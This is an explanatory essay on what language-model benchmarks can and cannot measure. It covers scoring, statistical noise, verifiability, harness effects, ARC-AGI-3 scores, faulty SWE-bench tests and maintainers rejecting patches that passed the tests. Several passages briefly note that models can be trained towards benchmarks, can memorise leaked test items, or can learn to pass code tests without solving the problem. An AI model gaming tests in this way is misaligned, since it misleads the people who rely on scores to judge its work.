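# Which aspects of language model quality benchmarks can and cannot measure

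## What a benchmark is and what its score claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and developers publish scores when they release a new model. The best-known benchmarks use tasks with results that can be checked, such as answering exam questions, solving mathematics problems and fixing software bugs. Users also care about things that are harder to check, such as whether a model understands what they meant, whether its prose and web pages are good, and how often they have to correct it.

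By late 2025 some users had begun to complain that benchmark scores did not capture the improvements they noticed most. Martin Alderson, in *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, described two in that November's models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced web designs he compared to a fairly good designer's, while other models gave him plain, near-identical pages full of emojis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could work on code for an hour or more before he had to correct it, on jobs where he would have had to "babysit" the earlier Sonnet 4.5. He knew of no benchmark for design taste, and he expected that most or all benchmarks did not measure how much babysitting a model needed. This is one user's impression, and there may have been relevant benchmarks he had not heard of.

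In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), Nathan Lambert "barely looked at the evaluation scores" when comparing new coding models from Anthropic and OpenAI that February. He thought OpenAI's Codex 5.3 was slightly better at finding and fixing bugs. But he had to spell out mundane chores for it, such as tidying up a set of changes and submitting them, and it sometimes skipped files or put things in odd places. He trusted Anthropic's Claude to work out the context. His complaint was mostly that benchmarks don't cover how much work a model is to use, which can be greater even when the model is the stronger coder.

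Some people still distrust benchmarks even as models improve. In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, from the summer of 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told readers to pay less attention to that model's very strong benchmarks and to try models themselves. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has seen models do very well on a benchmark and then fail as soon as its engineers used them. This customer story promotes Anthropic's own model, so it is weak evidence about the model, but Anthropic had little reason to invent a distrust of benchmarks.

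### From prompt to score

A benchmark has four parts: the tasks, the harness (the software around the model that supplies its context and tools and runs its actions), the scorer, and a rule for combining results, usually an average. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a simple example. In a sample question from Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the model must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart the energy levels of two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and for the shorter-lived of these two the uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that, and EvalScope's *GPQA Diamond* lists it as the answer.

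The harness puts the question and its options into a template with instructions on how to reply. Inspect Evals gives a version that allows only the word "ANSWER" and a letter, while EvalScope's version tells the model to think step by step first. A short program then finds the letter, compares it with the key and records a one if they match or a zero if they don't. The score is the average of these values. In Inspect Evals' runs from December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 71.7%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and Gemini 3 Pro got 92.9%, with a standard error of 1.8. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports averages between 74% and 80% for one model under different prompts and sampling settings, but chance could explain that spread because there are so few questions.

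A coding task needs more setup. SWE-bench Verified, an old benchmark but one that is easy to follow, contains 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from twelve open-source Python projects. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from the algebra library SymPy, where a function named kernS crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1). The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the human repair or the tests (Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). It can use the harness to search the project and to open and edit files, over many steps, until it has a proposed change.

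The scorer then runs two groups of tests on the changed code. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. For this bug, the test that matters is a single line that requires kernS to turn that input into the expression 2\*x/(x-1). The second group passed both before and after the repair, and rerunning it checks whether the change broke anything. A task counts as solved only if both groups pass, and the score is the share of the 500 tasks solved. The score does not measure how readable the change is or how much human supervision the work would have needed.

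Because so much software surrounds the model, the score reflects both the model and the harness. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Brand and Denain measured a score of 33% for a DeepSeek model using their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness.

Some benchmarks replace the answer key or set of tests with people, who rate an output or pick the better of two. Others use a model judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria).

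### What a score is evidence of

A score of 71.7% on GPQA Diamond means that a model chose the answer listed as correct on about 142 of 198 questions. Citing the score as a measure of scientific understanding claims more than that. Psychologists, who faced the same problem with personality tests, call a quality that can't be measured directly a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is taken to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics to illustrate two ways to check for it. A model that does better than average on one mathematics benchmark should also do better than average on another. Scores on the two should also correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a history quiz. If all the scores correlate equally well, the mathematics benchmarks may only be measuring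 a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

A proxy is something easy to measure that an evaluator scores in place of the quality of interest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Proxies also affect which benchmarks get built. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automatic scoring creates pressure to measure qualities that a machine can easily score. That pressure would partly explain why Alderson could name plenty of mathematics and coding benchmarks but none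 for taste.

Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the measurement. It has a standard formula:

reliability = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance between repeated runs)

A reliability of 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from real differences between the systems compared. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.39 for a single run on four scientific tasks, in an analysis that included runs that had missed a minimum standard. By the usual formula, averaging five runs would raise this to about 0.76.

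Scores on coding benchmarks also vary between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points from one run may be luck. Those models were fairly weak, and a recent one can be steadier. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs of 50 computer-use tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. An average can still hide inconsistency on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a Sonnet-based agent that attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, so a user would have to check its results on the other 12.

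A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

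That count depends on a judgement call. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions. For a hypothetical benchmark of 400 questions on which the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, their method gives an index of 0.93, "very high". Counting all 400 questions gives 0.24, "low". They also found that changing this setting barely affects the ranking of benchmarks but moves most of them to a different category, so the ranking deserves more trust than the figure of 29. Saturation is also not always bad, because if a benchmark was valid to begin with, it can mean that models have mastered the task.

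### How well benchmark authors support their claims

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers argue that their benchmarks are valid. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

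Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of the quality they were meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a stated and widely accepted definition. The most common scoring method was exact matching against a key, which 81.3% of benchmarks used at least in part, compared with 17.1% for model judges and 13.0% for human ratings. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, which looks worse given the run-to-run swings that Bjarnason and colleagues found. Only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

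These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and everything since 2024.

Its eight recommendations follow from the gaps. Authors should define the quality and keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose tasks that represent the whole range of the quality and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also plan for contamination, where test items end up in training data, use statistics to compare models, study the errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. The International Network's guidance repeats several of these points almost word for word.

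### Three questions to ask of any quality

Bean and colleagues' advice helps an author who has already decided what to measure. Whether a benchmark can capture a given quality in the first place depends on three things:

1. Do competent people agree on what is good?
2. Can an affordable, repeatable scorer track that judgement?
3. Does the score still track it once developers train towards it?

"Benchmarks cannot measure this" means something different depending on which of these gets a no.

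When competent people disagree about what is good, there is no single quantity for a score to measure, and spending more money or building a better scorer won't create one. Every programmer agrees that kernels should not crash, but two good designers may want different pages from the same brief. An evaluator can still learn something by reporting who the raters were and how their opinions varied, as Bean and colleagues recommend, but the result describes the taste of that group.

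Where people agree in their judgements but nobody has an easy way to reproduce them, the obstacle is practical and may be temporary. Alderson suggested having a panel of designers rank screenshots. That would work for any part of design on which designers agree, but they would have to do it again for each new model. Babysitting is harder to test. He plans with the model, watches it and interrupts when something looks wrong, so the test would need to include a person or a convincing stand-in. An automatic scorer would save human time, but it is useful only if its scores match human judgements, and the International Network advises evaluators to check this on a representative sample.

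Training can make a benchmark's scores unreliable even if they were sound when it was new. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once monetary policy relied on them, and Marilyn Strathern generalised this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists ways this happens to benchmarks, including training on data that contains the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to please its raters. These problems limit how long a benchmark can measure a quality, and the usual remedy is to supply new tasks.

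It is hard to say how fast benchmarks decay. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age is also ambiguous evidence of decay, because better models have had more time to appear since an older benchmark was released. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference in their data, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, provides more direct evidence. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues think the likely reason is that the original problems had leaked into training data.

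## Why tests, arithmetic and code suit benchmarks

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a lot of trial and error to solve but almost no effort to check. But fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people would take years.

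Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, and not just to sort them into right and wrong.

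People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Wei points out that adding two 900-digit numbers is about as hard to check as to do, because the checker has to repeat the whole addition. If the total is already in an answer key, the checker only has to compare two strings of digits. Similarly, code is tedious to judge by reading but quick to run against tests written beforehand.

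The benchmark's author does this work once, and everyone who later tests a model benefits. It can be a lot of work. Terminal Bench is a benchmark of difficult jobs done through a computer's command line, and according to *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), some of its tasks took months of back-and-forth and well over forty hours of an author's and a reviewer's time.

### Four checkable tasks compared

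A sum, a multiple-choice exam and a program with tests all fit Wei's list fairly well. So does a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, an author writes out both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. All four tasks scale easily, since a developer can run thousands of checks in parallel. They differ more in the other properties:

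| | 900-digit sum | Multiple-choice exam | Program with tests | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the scorer needs | The total | A key of letters | A set of tests | The theorem, written in Lean |
| What people agree on | The total | The best option, if the question is sound | How the program should behave in the tested cases | That the proof establishes the theorem as written |
| Time per check | Almost none | Almost none | Seconds to many minutes | Usually seconds to minutes |
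| Main source of noise | A mistake in the key | Lucky guesses | Cases the tests miss | A formal theorem that differs from the intended one |
| Partial credit | No | No | Possible, by share of tests passed | No |

Multiple-choice exams are noisier than they look because a model can guess correctly. With four options per question, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average. Even though the answer key is always right, a correct choice is only moderately good evidence that the model knew the answer.

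Lean's advantage is that the scorer needs no solution in advance. *Rethinking verifiability* makes a similar distinction between a coding task that comes with its own tests and competition mathematics, where the scorer relies on answers hidden from the model. An answer key can only cover questions that somebody has already answered, while a Lean checker can also score a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved, as long as a person has confirmed that the formal version matches the theorem mathematicians care about.

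Most benchmarks lack continuous reward on individual tasks, as Wei notes, but averaging many right-or-wrong results produces a score that can take many values. Some optimisation problems offer continuous reward on a single task. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests many candidate solutions, has worked on finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Any two valid answers can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon, with smaller being better.

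### What a two-point lead means

Cheap checking lets an evaluator ask many questions, and more questions give a more precise score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that the author could have written. The standard error estimates how far the score would typically move if the author had drawn a different sample. For right-or-wrong questions it is

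standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Suppose a second model scores 82% on the same benchmark. If an analyst has only the two totals, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −2.9 to +6.9 points, and the lead would have to be nearly five points for the interval to exclude zero. The second model answered ten more of these 500 questions correctly, but that is weak evidence that it would do better on new questions of the same kind.

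Paired comparison makes better use of the same data. Both models answered the same questions, so the analyst can compare them question by question and ignore how hard each question was. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, cancel out. What matters is the share on which exactly one model was right:

standard error of the lead = √((share where the models split − lead²) ÷ n)

If the models split on 20 of the 500 questions, with only the second model right on 15 and only the first right on 5, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the two-point lead is statistically significant. If they split on 80, with 45 going to the second model and 35 to the first, the standard error is 1.8 points and the lead could easily be luck. The totals are 80% and 82% in both cases, so a reader who sees only the totals can't tell which case applies.

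The 80-question split is closer to what happens in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified with its 500 coding tasks. The standard error of a paired lead was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On 500 questions at around 80%, that lowers the lead needed for significance from 4.9 points to about 3.5, so a two-point lead is usually still too small.

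Averaging repeated runs of a test can reduce noise more than pairing does. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging reduces only prediction noise, but in paired comparisons this was typically the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two total scores near 50% could detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowered this minimum to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4.

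Automatic checking makes large samples practical. A comparison of total scores alone would need roughly 3,000 questions for a lead of 82% to 80% to be statistically significant. A program could mark the answers in the time it takes to run them. A person who needed ten minutes for each answer would spend 500 hours on each model, and would have to repeat the work for the next release. An answer key also adds no noise to the scores, whereas human graders may disagree with each other or change their minds.

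Adding questions reduces a score's standard error less when the questions are related. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for one set of DROP results when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages. Reported error bars are often too narrow for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. Standard errors also don't account for mistakes in the answer key, which shift the score in the same direction on every run.

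### The same checker can train the model

Developers can also use a checker to improve a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times and the checker gives each attempt a reward, typically one for a pass and zero for a fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

One common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each pass gets +0.75, which pushes the model towards what it did in that attempt, and each fail gets −0.25, which pushes it away. If all eight pass or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So developers need many problems that the model solves some of the time, and a checker that can mark millions of attempts, which makes speed and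 scale at least as important in training as in testing.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He also expects AI to be much better at such tasks than at others, though that depends on how far its skills carry over to the other tasks.

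Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because there are hardly any popular hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. We would see the same record if AI had been improving equally quickly at everything. The mechanism gives stronger support, since a developer needs a good checker, or a substitute for one, to run the training loop.

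A developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark without having the actual test questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, describes a simple method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model writes new puzzles in the style of the benchmark and attempts them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that few of the real test questions would be unfamiliar to the model.

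The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. Their puzzles are grids of numbers that stand for colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC material, but much weaker evidence of a training loop, because ARC puzzles have been public since 2019.

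Contamination, the leak of test items into training data, is a narrower problem. The scorer still marks each answer correctly, but the model may have memorised the right ones. The usual defence is to keep the items secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on its 2025 competition, reports top scores only on hidden puzzles. But developers can still train on close imitations, so the foundation deliberately made the hidden tasks in its third benchmark unlike the public ones.

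### How quickly ARC-AGI-3 fell

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept only games that at least two of them had finished.

The scorer is a program that records which levels a player completes and how many actions each one takes. For each completed level,

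level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. The human figure comes from a fairly efficient player among those who completed the level. A model that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. The benchmark has all five of Wei's properties, including the continuous reward that most benchmarks lack.

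At release the best score was 0.5%. The record then rose as follows, mostly because of OpenAI's models:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. On 18 November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the 100% score along with users' complaints about the model's faults.

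The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier reasoning and moves they keep. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record of a game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but it also uses these settings in its own products.

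ARC Prize now publishes results from both standard and adapted harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. An adapted harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score of 70.3% is the better one for comparing models under equal conditions, while its adapted score of 100% is more useful to someone who plans to run it with OpenAI's own software. The choice of harness can also affect which model looks best. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% on that harness but 97.5% with its own adapter.

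A better harness explains only part of the rise, since scores on the standard harness also went from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months. It is unclear how much of the rest came from training on checkable rewards, because developers rarely publish what they train on and no published results separate practice on similar games from general improvement. GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

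Models have also reached high scores on other checkable benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. The winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year, according to Faisal. This is roughly what Wei predicted, and a checkable benchmark may now be useful for only a few months before its developers need a harder one. ARC Prize is already working on a fourth version. It also warns that the games in the third have fixed rules and definite goals, so they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

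### The argument from checkability

Checkable tasks are so convenient that it is tempting to conclude that benchmarks can't measure anything else. The argument goes like this:

1. A benchmark needs a scorer that repeats its verdicts and agrees with competent judges.
2. Answer keys and tests supply such a scorer.
3. Intent (what the user wants, including what the request leaves unsaid), prose, design and steering effort (the work of specifying, correcting and supervising) have no such scorer.

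Conclusion: benchmarks cannot measure intent, prose, design or steering effort.

The requirement in premise 1 is reasonable if it allows for some error. A scorer that counted words would give the same results every time, but it would measure length, so agreement with judges matters as well. Some random disagreement is tolerable. If a scorer wrongly failed one correct answer in ten at random, models that answered 80% and 82% of questions correctly would score about 72% and 73.8%, keeping their order with a slightly smaller gap. A scorer that wrongly failed only answers written in a certain style would do more damage, because it would lower some models' scores more than others, and adding questions would not fix that.

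Premise 2 is that answer keys and tests meet this standard. They meet it even though the people who write them make mistakes, because the judges share a standard for what counts as a mistake. Keys contain wrong answers, and tests can reject good programs or accept bad ones. But when someone points out that a key gives the wrong total for a sum, every competent person who checks will agree, and the author can correct it.

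Bercovich's rule for task authors is that a description is good enough if two experts could each write a checker from it and any solution that passed one would also pass the other. He also wants authors to run each checker hundreds of times without a failure, to test whether it gives the same verdict each time. These rules make sense only if experts agree on what counts as a correct result. Bercovich considers the checker the hard part of building a task, mainly because it has to accept every correct solution, and there may be several.

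Another objection is that heavy training might break the agreement between the scorer and the judges. This can't happen with sums, because a correct total is correct however the model learned to produce it. A Lean proof is nearly as safe if the formal theorem is the intended one and the model cannot tamper with the checker. The risk is greater for code tests, because a model can learn to pass them without solving the underlying problem. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for arithmetic and formal proofs and somewhat weaker for code, but it seems true for all three if it is only about correct results.

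Premise 3 is harder to judge, partly because "have no such scorer" is ambiguous. If it means that nobody has built one yet, the conclusion should be that benchmarks do not currently measure these qualities. Showing that they *cannot* measure them requires the stronger claim that no such scorer is possible.

The shortage of benchmarks for these qualities is weak evidence for the stronger claim. Bercovich tells authors to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun", and Wei thinks that benchmarks without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. Either could explain why people haven't built such benchmarks, even if they are possible. Premise 1 also allows the scorer to be a panel of people, provided its verdicts are consistent enough and match those of other competent judges. A working scorer for one of the four qualities would defeat the argument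 for that quality but leave the other three open.

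## When work that passes the check is still not good

Of the checkable tasks compared so far, programs with tests have the least reliable scorer, because a person has to decide which behaviour to test. The tests may reject good work, usually because they check for something the task never stated (a false fail), or accept poor work because they cover only part of what matters (a false pass).

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and a hidden test requires it to return 0 for an empty list. The task doesn't mention empty lists, and 0 is not the obvious answer. The function for averages in Python's statistics library raises an error instead. A function that did the same would be sensible but would fail the test.

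Suppose a function meant to average a list of numbers has only two tests. The list 1, 2, 3 must give 2, and the list 2, 4, 6 must give 4. A function that returns the middle number passes both, even though it would return 2 for the list 1, 2, 9, whose average is 4. Adding that list as a third test would catch the error. But no number of such tests would catch a function that computes every average correctly in 200 lines of repetitive code that nobody would want to maintain.

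False passes and false fails can also cancel out. If 60 of 100 patches (proposed code changes) are good, and the tests reject 12 of those while accepting 12 bad ones, the score is still 60%. The total is accurate, but a fifth of the patches that passed are bad.

### Good code that fails the tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to eliminate cases where correct solutions fail the tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

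OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

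In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One of these tasks came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make Pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that reads type hints correctly but uses another name fails before any test runs.

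Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out. In one SymPy task, the original human fix addressed three separate problems with a function, and the tests covered all three. The description mentioned only one, so models often fixed that one correctly and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A model that could pass none of those 82 would score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. Much of the apparent plateau in scores may therefore have come from flaws in the benchmark.

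OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Tests that reject correct solutions can thus give contaminated models an advantage, because a model trained on the original repair can supply an unstated requirement that is hard to infer from the description alone.

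Replacing the tests with a model judge does not necessarily solve the problem. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that builds benchmarks from the company's own past code changes. The judge, GPT-5.5, compares a model's patch with the change Meta's engineers made and scores the patch from 0 to 100. The patch passes if its score is above a set threshold.

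Three engineers then reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks, one engineer per task, along with the judge's verdicts on two models' patches. They rated 40 of the 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge failed a patch for lacking details that the task description had omitted, such as the priority of certain items. Most of the arguable verdicts had the same cause. The sample is small, and the engineers could see the judge's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. But the errors match those in OpenAI's audit, where scoring also relied on information about the original engineers' work that the model wasn't given.

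Shahidi and colleagues accept a benchmark only if stronger models beat weaker ones on it. They point out that this check can't detect vague descriptions that lower every model's score equally, because the ranking stays the same.

After withdrawing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The faults include overly strict tests, missing requirements, and tests that check too little, so that an incomplete repair can pass. Human reviewers considered this last fault the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

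The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails fewer than 20% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be lucky guesses or memorised answers, and others could be incomplete repairs that still passed the tests.

### Passing code that maintainers would reject

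The maintainers of a software project decide which patches to merge into its code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers whether they would merge AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks (METR, 2026). A similar METR study in 2025 covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR did the reviewing itself. Those tasks also required much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17 in the newer study, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

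The 2026 study used 296 patches from five models, ranging in age from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's twelve projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed each patch much as they would a real contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They could accept it or request changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

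They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this as a baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. With this adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without it, they rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers rather than tests decided which patches passed, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

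METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% figure comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could then mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. "Roughly half" is a loose estimate, but even at 62%, maintainers would still reject a large share of the patches that passed.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder, a news site, reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Better tests could catch functional errors, at least in principle, but catching poor style would need a different kind of scorer.

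Some models that scored about the same on the tests differed in code quality. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the two models did about equally well on the tests. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Someone choosing between the two by benchmark score would have missed this difference, which mattered to the maintainers.

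This may not be a limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models are also old, so the study doesn't show how often maintainers would reject patches from current ones. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

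It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counts only models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A growing gap would fit the idea that developers were training towards the tests at the expense of everything else.

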